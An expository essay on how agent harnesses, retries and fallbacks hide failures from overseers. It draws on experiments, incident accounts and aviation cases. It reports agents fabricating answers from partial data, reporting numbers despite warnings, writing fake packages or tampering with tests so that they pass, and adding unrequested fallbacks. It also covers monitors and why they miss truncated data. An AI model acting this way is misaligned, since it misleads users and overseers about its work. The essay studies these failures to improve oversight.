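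Two other changes were also affecting quality during March and April, each for different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline. At first, Anthropic found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. It took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released the fix on 10 April. Engineers later gave the faulty code to Anthropic's automated reviewer. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the related code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic says users' feedback and reproducible examples made it possible to identify the problems, and it now plans to have more staff use the exact public version.

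The agent raised no error, since a model has no way to detect that reasoning is missing from its context. An overseer who reads a transcript could be misled too. Clearing changes the request sent to the model, but the harness may still keep the full conversation on disk. An overseer reading that copy would see a sound reason at step 12 and an inexplicable action at step 30, and might blame the model's judgement. To see what was in the model's context at step 30, they would need the request as the harness sent it, or at least a record of each clearing.

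### The case for leaving failures in the context

Harnesses sometimes clear failures on purpose so that the model can start fresh. Yichao Ji's team at Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent, came to think this was a mistake. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, Ji (2025) argues that a model becomes less likely to try something similar to a failed action when it can see that action and the resulting error. If the harness removes them, the model may choose the same action again for the same reasons.

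Ji bases this claim on rebuilding the product four times and gives no measurements. The experiment by Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues offers some indirect support, because models completed fewer tasks when the history wrongly reported that a database write had failed. That result suggests an accurate history helps, but it doesn't establish that an agent benefits from keeping every failed attempt, including ones that changed nothing.

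Keeping everything in context causes problems, most of which Ji describes. A typical Manus task takes about 50 tool calls, and the model receives the accumulated history at each one. Web pages and documents can overflow even a large context, and models tend to get worse as the context grows. Models also imitate patterns they see. In Ji's example, an agent reviewing 20 CVs starts repeating similar actions because the earlier ones are in its context. Fifteen failed logins might likewise lead an agent to repeat similar attempts, though Ji doesn't make that connection.

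Deleting a short error message from an agent's context can cost more than keeping it. The model can reuse cached text only while the start of the conversation stays identical, so deleting a failed action from the middle makes it process everything after that point again at full price. In July 2025, Ji put that price at $3 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read) for Claude Sonnet, compared with 30 cents for cached text.

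Manus shortens an agent's context by removing only what the agent can fetch again. The harness can drop the text of a web page if it keeps the address, or the contents of a document if it keeps the file's location. The same method would work for failures if the harness kept one line in the context, such as a note that a payment call failed at 02:14, and saved the full error to a file. But the original has to remain available and unchanged, and a web page can change between visits, while an error file inside the sandbox is lost when the harness rebuilds the sandbox.

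## Checking what the agent does when a tool fails

Retries, fallbacks and restarts run prewritten code, so an engineer can read it to work out what it will hide. The model also repairs failures, but without code that an engineer can read. When a tool returns an error message or half a table, the model still writes a next step, and its answer can be fluent and well formed even if the data doesn't support it. To learn what an agent does after a tool fails, an overseer has to break the tool and compare the agent's answer with the truth.

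### How an error message became a platform crisis

In one of Wu's cases, an error ended up in a finished report. A nightly job on Wu's assistant used a model to pick out interesting signals from about 290 notes, and then used a model to combine those signals into a digest. One night, a malformed character in text copied from the web cut a request short, and the adapter rejected the request with an HTTP 400 error. The script printed its errors on the same output channel as its results. The program that called the script saved everything on that channel, so the store of signals filled up with lines such as "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".

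The prompt for the digest asked for themes across the notes. The model used error messages to write a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a website that hosts AI models). The assistant sent this to Wu as a routine digest, and no alarm went off. Wu calls such failures "fail-plausible" because the system turns an internal error into believable false output.

The most important fix was a single redirection in the script that sent error messages to a separate channel, so they could no longer be mistaken for data. Wu also added prompt instructions not to invent facts, but treats them as the last layer of defence.

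A working alert can cause the same problem. In another of Wu's cases, a monitoring script raised an alert, and the system stored it in the chat history as an ordinary message from the assistant. Thirty-six minutes later, Wu asked an unrelated question about software architecture. The model replied that it had received a follow-up task from the alert and told Wu to change a security setting in macOS. Wu's system now removes alerts from the conversation before the model reads it.

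### Which faults lead to false answers

Wu's cases show how a false answer can arise, but not how often. Kaynar and colleagues measured the rate in a testbed with real files and file permissions, real databases and a local web server. They wrote 30 tasks, each needing a minimum of between two and seven tool calls. Every task had a known answer and a second way to reach it if the first failed.

The researchers then broke one tool call per run in one of nine ways. Retrying cleared three of these fault types half the time and never cleared the other six. Four agents, built on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, completed 2,100 runs with a fault. A separate model compared each final answer with the truth and classified it as correct, a fabrication or an honest failure. An answer counted as correct however the agent reached it. A fabrication stated something wrong or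 unsupported as fact, and an honest failure reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

| Fault | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data, returned as a success | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
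| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Program exits with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| File or record not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Partial data was the worst fault for every agent. The true rate is probably higher than 38.3%, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault fired, the tool's output had nothing in it to degrade. Refused permission, by contrast, stopped the agents from getting the answer but mostly led them to admit it. (The agents could not change the permissions themselves in these runs, though a separate test allowed it.)

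The four agents fabricated at very different rates. DeepSeek-V4 did so in 5.5% of its runs and Llama-3.1-8B in 25.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the correct answer nearly as often as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9% of the time against 67.6%) but fabricated in 19.0% of its runs. An engineer who compared the two only on correct answers would miss the difference in fabrication, which matters most to an overseer.

The type of fault accounted for about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model for about 4%, which only weakly supports Kaynar and colleagues' conclusion that the fault matters more than the model. Most of the variation came from other things, such as the task. The difference between partial data and the other faults is still large enough to act on.

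The team also found that anyone repeating the test could get inconsistent results if they classify runs by behaviour. Two models that sorted runs into categories such as "retry loop" or "drift" agreed on only 67% of them, but they agreed on 94% when they compared answers with the truth.

### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated answers less often when they retried more. When a tool call kept visibly failing, 7.0% of runs with three or more retries ended in fabrication, compared with 20.7% of runs with one retry or none. However, the agents that retried three or more times were correct in only 10.9% of runs.

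When a tool returns partial or malformed data, the agent sees no error that would prompt a retry. In 554 of the 609 runs where such a fault occurred, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. This is silent ingestion, the same failure as on the invoice night. It is unclear whether repeating the call would have helped, because so few agents did it.

Faults differ in several ways at once, so the researchers ran another experiment to isolate the effect of the tool's reply. They broke the same call in the same task each time and changed only the reply.

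| What the tool returned | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 35.2% | 22.8% | 42.0% |
| A valid but empty result | 19.8% | 24.7% | 55.6% |
| A statement that the data was unavailable | 16.0% | 23.5% | 60.5% |

The plain refusal also led to more correct answers. An agent told that its data is missing can look for it elsewhere, and every task in the testbed had another way to get it. For DeepSeek-V4, fabrication fell from 25% with partial data to zero with a refusal. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell only from 37% to 33%, so a clear error message is not enough to prevent fabrication in every model.

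When a tool wrapper receives only half a table, its designer can have it pass the data on as a success or return an error. Returning an error is safer, even though it looks like worse service.

### Reasoning, an honesty instruction and a monitor

Kaynar and colleagues tried three changes on the same tasks. First they removed the agents' written reasoning, so each agent issued its next action directly. The share of correct answers stayed the same, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% on partial data. Reasoning apparently gives the agent a chance to notice that a result looks incomplete. A team that turns reasoning off to save money could see no change in its success rate while more of its failures become false answers.

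Adding a short instruction to report unavailable data and never make up a value lowered fabrication to 13.7%, with almost no loss of correct answers. Most of the improvement came from faults with an explicit error, such as refused permission, where fabrication dropped from 15% to 6%. The instruction didn't help with partial data, where fabrication went from 38% to 40%, because an agent that hasn't noticed that data is missing has no reason to think the instruction applies.

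The third change was a monitor, a second and stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Once an error had appeared, the monitor reviewed each step the agent took and could send it up to five corrections per run. It also checked the final answer. In an early version of this check, the monitor judged only whether the answer was fabricated, and it rejected 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones. The researchers replaced that judgment with four checks, three of them written in ordinary code.

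| Check | Method | Reason to send the answer back | A total computed from half the rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Code | None of the main values in the answer appears in any tool output | Passes, because the recalculation below accounts for it |
| Surface | Code | The answer states no value that code can check | Passes, because it states a number |
| Recalculation | Code | A sum, average or count differs from one recomputed from the retrieved rows | Passes, because the same half of the rows gives the same total |
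| Drift | Model | The answer addresses a different question from the one the user asked | Passes |

An answer that fails a check goes back to the agent, which may revise it once. With the full monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the drift check, the code checks reduced fabrication to 13.4%. The monitor made an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run.

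The monitor barely helped with truncated data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. As the last column of the table shows, none of the four checks tests whether the data is complete. Grounding and recalculation compare the answer with what the tools returned, and the agent that added up half the rows had added them correctly. The step-by-step review didn't help much because it starts only after an error appears. The monitor did nothing in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs.

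### What agents do with a warning

To catch a bad result that looks fine, the harness needs information that the result does not contain. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, by Sajib Acharjee Dip, Brian Ouyang and Lala Motlhabi, tests a way to get that information and then examines who should act on it.

They began by sending slightly wrong requests to 15 public research databases through their APIs, the interfaces that programs use to query them. Ten of the 15 ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, with a success code and no warning. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned 2,921,148 when the correct count was 4,225. The team could test 14 of the databases with a request for too many results per page, and six of those returned fewer results than requested without reporting an error. Three databases ignored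 a filter whose value contained a typo. In all, 11 of the 15 failed silently in at least one way. The other four rejected the bad requests, so failing silently is a design choice.

The main experiment used a catalogue of 400 made-up records. Agents had to count the records that met two or three conditions, but the server misapplied the conditions or altered the count. The server returned only a number, so the agents had nothing else to inspect.

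The harness, however, could send more queries to check for errors. Suppose an agent queries an API for the number of a supplier's invoices that are unpaid. The harness also queries for the number that are not unpaid and for the total. If the results are 40, 60 and 100, the first two add up to the third. If the API ignores the payment filter, it returns 100 each time, and the first two add up to 200 instead. The harness can then tell that at least one count is wrong without knowing the right answer.

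Dip and colleagues then tested the effect of having this evidence separately from the effect of being able to act on it. They had another model judge each result. Without the extra counts, the judge did not help. Agents gave wrong answers in 71.7% of runs when it advised them and in 70.8% when the harness blocked whatever it rejected. With the extra counts, the judge flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but agents still gave wrong answers in 71.2% of runs when it only advised them. When the harness blocked what the judge rejected, the figure fell to 6.1%.

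The agents mostly failed to act on good advice. In 77.4% of the runs that the informed judge flagged, the agent reported the suspect number anyway. Agents did the same in 64.4% of the runs where an earlier version of the harness's check gave a plain warning. They had registered the warning, since their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned it. An overseer who reads only the number in the report would miss both the lower confidence and any mention of the warning.

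### Withholding the result

The same study compared several ways a harness can respond when its check fails. These are the shares of faulty runs that ended in a wrong answer, for seven models with downloadable weights and three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models.

| What the harness does | Seven open models, average | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
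| Warns the agent | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warns, and the prompt allows "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| Accepts only counts that passed a check, but leaves the bad number visible | 8.8% | 31.5% | 34.0% | 36.1% |
| Removes the bad number and accepts only counts that passed a check | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

Warnings can work, and Sol nearly always acted on them once the prompt allowed it to give no number. But Luna, from the same family, was still wrong in 45.1% of runs, and the open models' error rates ranged from 0% to 59%. A team that relies on warnings would have to retest them whenever it changed models, and a harness that falls back to a substitute model may make that change without notifying the team. When the harness withheld the number, no model was wrong in more than 4% of runs.

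Hiding the bad number from the agent matters as well as rejecting it. When agents could still see the number, they often tried different queries until one passed the check, then reported the count from that query.

The drawback is that the user usually gets no answer on faulty runs. The open models' correct answers on these runs fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, and nearly all the rest became "cannot be determined". Accuracy on fault-free tasks did not change. The researchers calculate that if a quarter of calls were faulty, the guarded agents would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong, while unguarded agents would answer 90% and get 24.6% wrong. The guarded agents are clearly better for approving invoices, but may not be for a rough literature search.

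Agents recovered far better when the harness could reject a bad request before sending it. On nine of the real databases, the team gave agents documentation with one filter name wrong. The harness compared each request with the database's published list of parameters and returned an error if a name wasn't on it, which alerted the agent to a fault that would otherwise have gone unreported. With this and the other checks in place, correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%. The parameter check did as well on its own. On several databases, the error message also listed the valid names, so the agent could correct its request.

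Dip and colleagues also tried having the harness repair the count by working it out another way. This recovered the right count 57.3% of the time on the faults they had designed it for. They then wrote six new kinds of fault and ran 216 tasks through the harness alone. With repair, the harness returned 102 wrong counts, including 49 wrong repairs that it had labelled as verified. When it instead withheld counts that failed its check, it returned 53 wrong ones, all from faults the check could not detect. A mistaken repair labelled "verified" is worse for an overseer than the original fault, because the label discourages anyone from checking the count.

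These results have limits. The fall to 1.7% applies to faults that the check was suited to. On the six new kinds, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%. The GPT-5.6 runs on the catalogue took place on the internal platform of Genentech, a biotechnology company, which does not allow the team to publish the logs.

### Code that swallows errors

A system can report a false success even when no model is running at the moment of failure. The fallback in Wu's weekly review job was a plain script that always recorded that the model had done the work. Wu describes it as a hallucination written in shell script. The script's output passed casual inspection for weeks, and six problems in the same job each made the others harder to see.

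Coding agents now write many scripts of this kind, and programmers complain that the agents add fallbacks nobody requested. In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, Goedecke gives the example of asking an agent to group wiki pages by topic with a particular clustering algorithm. The agent also wrote a simpler method, such as sorting page names alphabetically, to use if the algorithm failed. Someone who tests the program may be testing the simpler method without realising it.

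Columbia DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026) reports similar behaviour from a more systematic study. The university group built more than 15 applications with five coding tools in late 2025 and recorded hundreds of failures. In a journal app, the agent used a placeholder instead of a real access key for the AI service meant to summarise each entry. Every call failed, but the app displayed a ready-made summary that began "Today was a good day". In another version, the code caught the error and wrote it to the browser's developer console, while the user saw a "Generating…" message that never went away.

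Unlike either account above, *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) compares agents with human programmers, who also write code that hides errors. It uses a scanner that looks for code likely to hide failures, such as a function that tries to save data, catches the error if saving fails, and returns "ok" either way. Parris scanned 955 files attributed to AI and 955 human-written files of similar size in the same languages. The AI files averaged 0.435 serious findings each, compared with 0.242 for the human files. The largest gap was in the handling of exceptions (the errors a program raises while running), with 263 findings in the AI files and 185 in the human files.

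The ratio of 1.8 deserves some caution because Parris wrote the scanner to look for a pattern already noticed in AI-written code, its severity ratings are rules of thumb, and the files came from different projects with different purposes. On other checks, including unexplained fallbacks and misleading confidence, the two groups scored about the same, and human programmers did worse at supervising background tasks.

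*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), by contrast, found that overall, code changes submitted by agents were slightly less likely than human ones to introduce a bug. Both findings can be true, because the researchers identified bugs by tracing back from later commits whose messages mentioned a fix or a failure. A handler that swallows errors would not be counted until somebody noticed it.

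Parris and Goedecke both suspect training is the cause, because code that runs to the end probably earns more reward than code that stops with an error. This explanation is plausible, but neither tested it.

For an overseer, the cause matters less than where the code ends up. If a coding agent writes the wrapper around the currency service, yesterday's exchange rate can become the substitute without anyone having decided that it should. A reviewer can look for this directly by finding each place where the code catches an error and checking what it returns next. Having a model do the review may not be enough. When Parris gave one three files that the scanner had faulted, it passed two of them on every check. (The scanner may have been too strict, of course.)

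### Giving a coding agent a way to stop

Coding agents also face tasks that they cannot complete honestly. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a student report from Uppsala University, Robin Matter (2026) studied agents whose job is to install a program and get its tests running. Matter built test projects that needed a package the agent had no legitimate way to obtain. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake package or tampered with the tests. In nearly all the first runs, the agents wrote a fake package, and the two existing harnesses mostly recorded a success.

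Matter then added a rule to one harness's prompt that prohibited home-made replacements and told the agent to report that it could not set up the project. Fabrication fell from 16 of 16 runs to 15 of 24. Some agents recalled the rule and broke it in the same step. One decided that writing the missing package was "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

Matter built a simpler agent to study more closely what would help. In each condition, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna each had 16 runs on impossible projects.

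- A tool for reporting problems, with no rule against fakes, made no difference. Neither model ever used it.
- A direct rule in the system prompt, without the tool, stopped Luna completely and cut Qwen's fakes to 3. But Qwen's other 13 runs carried on until they hit the step limit, and none of them reported the problem.
- The rule and the tool together, in a harness that ended the run as soon as it accepted a report, produced no fakes from either model. Qwen reported the problem in 15 runs and ran out of steps in one.

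No agent falsely reported a problem on a project that could be installed properly. The samples are small. Matter also did not test the rule and the tool together without the automatic ending, so nobody knows how much the ending contributed.

The harness could also cancel the benefit. Matter moved the same combination into Repo2Run, an existing setup agent that reminds the model after every step to get the tests running. All 16 runs still ended with passing tests, which meant the agent had faked something. The combination worked there only after Matter changed how the agent called its tools, replaced the prompt and removed the reminder. A team that adds "report problems honestly" to a prompt should therefore check what other instructions the harness repeats.

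### Advice and decisions

These experiments suggest that if the harness can establish that a result is bad, it should withhold the result rather than let the model decide whether to use it. An instruction to be honest is still worth including, because it is easy to add and helps when the tool reports an error. But its effect varies with the model and the rest of the prompt, and it helps least with truncated data, where the agent doesn't detect the problem.

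The decision is only as reliable as the check it is based on. In Repo2Run, code made the decision, but it checked only whether the tests could be loaded, and a fake package is enough to make them load. The check has to look for a result that the agent can't easily fake and the fault can't easily produce.

On the invoice night, the harness could have queried the database for the number of invoices that had arrived that day and compared it with the length of the list. With a count of 1,200 and a list of 600, the harness could have withheld the list so that the agent could not approve anything from it. If the overloaded database had also counted only 600, the check would have passed. To catch this, the harness would have needed a figure from outside the database, such as the number of invoices the company's email system had received.

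## How overseers lose an accurate picture of the system

After three months, a manager at the invoice company has to decide whether the agent may approve larger invoices on its own. The incident log shows about two minor failures a week, so the system looks safe enough to be given that authority.

The manager concludes that the system is safe because the log shows few incidents. In doing so, the manager assumes that failures end up in the log, that the faults automatic recovery repaired carry no information about the faults it will miss, and that recovery will keep repairing the same share of faults. Any of these assumptions can be false without any change in the log.

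### Two failures a week

Suppose one system has 100 faults a week and repairs 98% of them, while another has 50 and repairs 96%. If only unrepaired faults are logged, both logs show two failures a week, and an overseer who reads only the logs cannot tell the systems apart. But if both repair rates fell by 10 percentage points, the first system would log 12 failures a week and the second would log 7.

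| | 100 faults, 98% repaired | 50 faults, 96% repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in an ordinary week | 2 | 2 |
| Failures if the repair rate drops by ten percentage points | 12 | 7 |
| Failures if recovery stops working altogether | 100 | 50 |

The two columns could also describe the same system at different times, with the right-hand column showing January and the left-hand column showing June. In that case, the system's faults have doubled, but its recovery code has improved just enough that the log looks the same in both months.

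Real changes also take longer to detect in counts this small. If faults occur independently, a system that averages two failures a week will have four or more in about one week out of seven by chance, so an overseer who sees four has little reason to worry. A rise from 50 faults to 100 would stand out in the first week, because a weekly count that averages 50 usually varies by only about seven in either direction. The log leaves out the repaired faults, which are the larger and more informative sample.

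All of this assumes that the log catches every failure that recovery misses. If it catches half, two entries mean four failures.

### Who noticed the failures in Wu's system

Logs can miss most silent failures, as Wu's personal assistant shows. The system had 827 automated checks of its own rules in addition to its tests, yet roughly 70% of the silent failures were noticed only when a person read what the assistant had sent. In Wu's examples, the person noticed that "this digest looks shallow" or that yesterday's analysis was missing.

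Wu then set aside 30 minutes a week to read the output, with no coding allowed, and kept finding more this way than the automated checks did. Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the system's audit, as it stood beforehand, could have caught them. It could have fully caught none and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the cause was of a kind that no check had covered.

Wu reports silences lasting from 13 hours to 60 days. The shortest of these began when the agent finished a task and wrote "task complete" notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The agent treated this as an ordinary filename, but the software running it treated any text in that file as a signal to have the model answer with a fixed acknowledgement whenever nothing needed attention. The gateway removes such acknowledgements from outgoing messages, so for 13 hours every message from the user got an empty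 reply, even though each component worked as designed.

The 60-day case involved a backup to an external disk. macOS was denying scheduled jobs access to the disk. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned nothing, and the diagnosis software recorded the empty results as normal. Wu ruled out six explanations before finding the refusals in the macOS log. Elsewhere, Wu calls this a 60-day investigation, so somebody evidently knew about the fault for much of that time, and it probably went unnoticed for less than 60 days.

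Failures went unnoticed longest when the fault was far from anything that could observe it, such as in operating-system permissions or in monitoring software. This distance mattered more than the complexity of the code. In Wu's experience, noticing a silent failure took ten to a hundred times as long as fixing it. The longest delay is unknown because the collection excludes failures that nobody had noticed by the end of the study.

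### Gray failure

Wu connects these cases to gray failure, a term Huang and colleagues introduced in 2017 for cloud components that get worse while failure-detection software reports them as healthy. Its defining feature is "differential observability", meaning that the application using the component is affected by problems the monitor doesn't detect.

Overseers can lose an accurate picture of a system when a monitor tests a component with requests unlike those its users make. For example, a monitor might send the invoice database a tiny query every minute and get a prompt answer, while an agent requests 1,200 invoices and gets 600. Both results are accurate, but only the agent's shows the failure. Ten more monitors sending tiny queries would also report the database as healthy.

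In an ordinary gray failure, the user at least notices a slow page or missing data. An agent can hide those signs too, by turning the fault into a believable report. When Wu's assistant sent its analysis of the imaginary platform crisis, the monitors and the digest both looked normal, so only someone who knew something about the subject could detect the failure.

A record with gaps like these would also fail to show deliberate misbehaviour by an agent.

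### What the autopilot hid on Comair flight 3272

Repaired faults often share a cause with the faults that recovery misses. On the invoice night, the overload that caused the repaired timeout also cut the invoice list in half. Sometimes faults are unrelated, and a repaired one doesn't help predict others. But an overseer has to see the repaired faults to find out whether they share a cause with others.

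Aviation has a well-documented case of automation compensating for a growing problem. On 9 January 1997, Comair flight 3272, a turboprop with 29 people aboard, was descending towards Detroit through icy cloud with its autopilot on. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998) that a thin, rough layer of ice had probably built up on the wings. The ice may have been too thin for the pilots to notice, but it increased drag and reduced lift.

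Pilots can sometimes detect ice from the way an aircraft flies, for example if it needs more power than usual to hold its speed. On this flight, the autopilot flew the aircraft through a series of descents, turns and speed changes. The investigators concluded that the pilots therefore "might not have perceived the airplane's gradually deteriorating performance".

FAA's *Embraer EMB-120RT*, a review by the US aviation regulator, describes the flight recorder data from a crash that killed everyone aboard. The aircraft levelled off at 4,000 feet and began a left turn. As the left bank steepened past 23 degrees, the autopilot turned the control wheel to the right to resist it, but the bank kept increasing. Beyond 45 degrees, the autopilot disconnected, and without its resistance the aircraft rapidly rolled to 140 degrees, well past vertical. The crew lost control after about 25 seconds at 4,000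 feet.

The NTSB blamed the crash on the FAA's inadequate certification standards for icing and its failure to make airlines adopt a safer de-icing procedure and suitable minimum speeds. It listed the crew's low airspeed and the airline's unclear guidance on speeds as contributing factors. It did not name the autopilot as the cause. The case is good evidence that automatic correction can hide a worsening problem, but weaker evidence about how much the hiding contributed to the crash.

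It also affects whether people can learn from earlier, less serious events. The same type of aircraft had been in six icing incidents between 1989 and 1995, all involving an unintended loss of speed and a roll. The NTSB concluded that if the pilots had known the details of those incidents and the manufacturer's revised advice, they might have flown more cautiously or switched on the wing de-icing equipment. Comair had sent its pilots a memo about the incidents' main causes but had not adopted the revised procedure.

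After the crash, investigators recommended that turboprop crews switch off the autopilot and fly by hand whenever they activate the anti-icing systems, according to the trade magazine article *As winter nears, turn off autopilot in icing* (AIN, 2009). Crews lose the convenience of automatic correction, but they can feel what the autopilot would have been correcting in the conditions where they most need to.

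Agent systems rarely require an overseer to take control within 25 seconds, so the lesson about sudden handovers applies to only a few of them. Hidden trends are a much more common problem. A harness that needs one retry per night in March and forty in June is compensating for a problem, but the morning report can look the same throughout.

### Automation that compensates without comment

The general pattern was familiar before the Comair crash. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) argued that automation causes trouble when it doesn't keep people informed, rather than because there is too much of it. In one of the paper's cases, a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. The crew had no time to work out what was wrong, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control.

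In another case, an autopilot held an airliner level while fuel poured from one wing and the weight became uneven. The second officer noticed that the fuel in one tank was falling although the engines were drawing from a different tank. The captain then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer switched off the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll.

Making information available is evidently not enough to ensure that people notice it. The autopilot physically turns the wheel in front of the crew, but they noticed this only after the fuel gauge gave them a reason to look. Norman later took part in an informal rerun in a flight simulator, and the second officer also missed the wheel, despite having read the report of the original incident.

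Norman asks the reader to imagine that the captain hands control to the first officer instead of to the autopilot. The first officer would correct the same drift, but would probably mention having to correct it "more and more". The autopilot corrects it without reporting this. Norman suggests that designers leave such reports out because the automation can do its job without them. Retry code also works without reporting its retries, so a programmer can consider it finished once the call succeeds.

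Norman thought the automation of 1989 was not intelligent enough to make such remarks about problems its designers had not foreseen. A language model can write them easily, but only about the corrections it sees, and it does not see retries that a client library makes silently. The remark also has to reach someone who will act on it. In the experiments with faulty databases, agents often mentioned a warning and reported the suspect number anyway.

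Aircraft are easier to oversee than agents in one respect, because an autopilot's corrections always move the control wheel, while an agent's harness leaves no sign of its corrections unless a programmer has added one. Agent overseers do have more time if a record was saved, because they can review it at their own pace.

### People who rarely have to intervene

Someone has to deal with the faults that automatic recovery cannot fix, and successful recovery can make that person worse at the job. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in factories, power plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which tend to be rare and difficult.

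To handle such a case, an operator needs, among other things, practiced skills, which fade without use, and a current understanding of the process. Bainbridge describes operators of manual plants arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator called in by an alarm has to act without that preparation.

Watching is a poor substitute for doing the work. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Asking operators to write down readings does not solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects, so that operators do not see the failure until it is beyond control. Bainbridge recommends that "automatic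 systems should fail obviously", and concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training.

The paper is a short argument based on earlier research, not a new experiment. The loss of knowledge it describes applies to agents. After six quiet months, the company's engineer may not remember how the agent gets its list of suppliers, or may have joined too recently to have known. Some of the paper does not apply, because overseeing an invoice agent takes no physical skill and few people watch one continuously for half an hour.

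*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites more recent evidence from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. After clinics introduced AI to help find growths, doctors' detection rates fell in procedures done without it. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but it measures the effect Bainbridge predicted, in skilled professionals doing real work.

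The same paper distinguishes three problems that are easily confused. A capable engineer may not have followed what the system has been doing lately, a clerk may defer to the agent's report, and a reviewer may have lost the skill to check that report. A better dashboard could help the engineer but would not help the reviewer.

Agents also make the work harder to follow. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incidents with coding agents, points out that every step from interpreting a request to carrying out the action can appear to the user as a single chat exchange. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that Bainbridge's irony applies to agents and that even experts rely on them too much, especially when working slightly outside their own field. An experienced programmer working in an unfamiliar language is one example. Overseers are often in that position,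 because an agent's work can involve databases, accounting rules and email in one night.

Automatic recovery also has limits. Wu's fallback provider kept the daily jobs going until its free quota ran out, much as the 747's autopilot held the aircraft steady until the autopilot reached the end of its range. A repair rate measured before such a limit is very weak evidence of the rate afterwards.

### When outcomes are enough

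The best reply to these objections is that an agent should be judged by its outcomes. If the company's agent pays the right bills, a database timeout along the way has harmed nobody. Treating every retry as a sign of danger would waste engineers' time and could give them more alarms than they can handle. Gray's survey of Tandem systems partly supports this reply, since a second process successfully took over after 131 of 132 software faults.

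An overseer can leave most automatic repairs alone when somebody other than the agent can see the outcome soon and the repair produces the correct result instead of a plausible substitute. A retry that fetches the same web page two seconds later meets both conditions. The load and the software also need to stay much the same, so that past results are a reasonable guide to future ones.

The invoice agent does not meet them. A payment to a disputed supplier looks like any other payment, and the supplier has no reason to complain. The first sign of trouble might be an audit a year later. The manager also proposes to change the conditions by raising the limit. Three months of small invoices show little about what a mistake would cost at the higher limit, and they could easily miss a failure that happens once a year.

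An outcome record can still support the manager's decision if it comes from an independent check. The clerk could compare fifty randomly chosen approved invoices with the original orders and the list of disputes. If all fifty were right, that would be better evidence than an empty log, though it would not rule out an error that affects one invoice in a hundred.

### Agents as first responders

In August 2026, a dispute began over whether agents should also take over the first response to faults. Software teams usually keep an engineer on call, and monitoring software pages that person when a measurement crosses a threshold. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that teams do this only because human attention is scarce. To avoid waking engineers too often, teams set high thresholds and ignore weak signals, such as a response time that has gradually risen by 3%, whereas an agent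 can investigate every signal.

In Tane's proposal, agents investigate every alert. They close false alarms with their reasoning attached, fix what they can, and page an engineer only for new problems they cannot solve, with the evidence already assembled. Tane is building a company on this idea. It could provide something close to the running commentary that Norman wanted, covering many faults that nobody investigates today, but only if people read the agents' notes. Otherwise, they will see little sign of the faults that the agents handle.

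Hochstein (2026) replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. Hochstein expects agents to fix many routine problems, but worries about a problem they can't fix and don't recognize as beyond their ability. The agents would try to repair it and make things worse, and people would step in only after several failed attempts. Those people would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents did about it, while the agents might still be making changes. This is a prediction, and Hochstein gives no example of such an outage.

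*AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* (Kalache, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents that handle incidents. Engineers safely learn how their systems fail by fixing routine incidents, so they lose that practice when an agent fixes them instead. Kalache predicts that the average time to fix an incident will fall while complex incidents take longer, so a manager who tracked only the average would see an improvement. Kalache gives no measurements, and works at Rootly, an incident-response company that offers training simulations.

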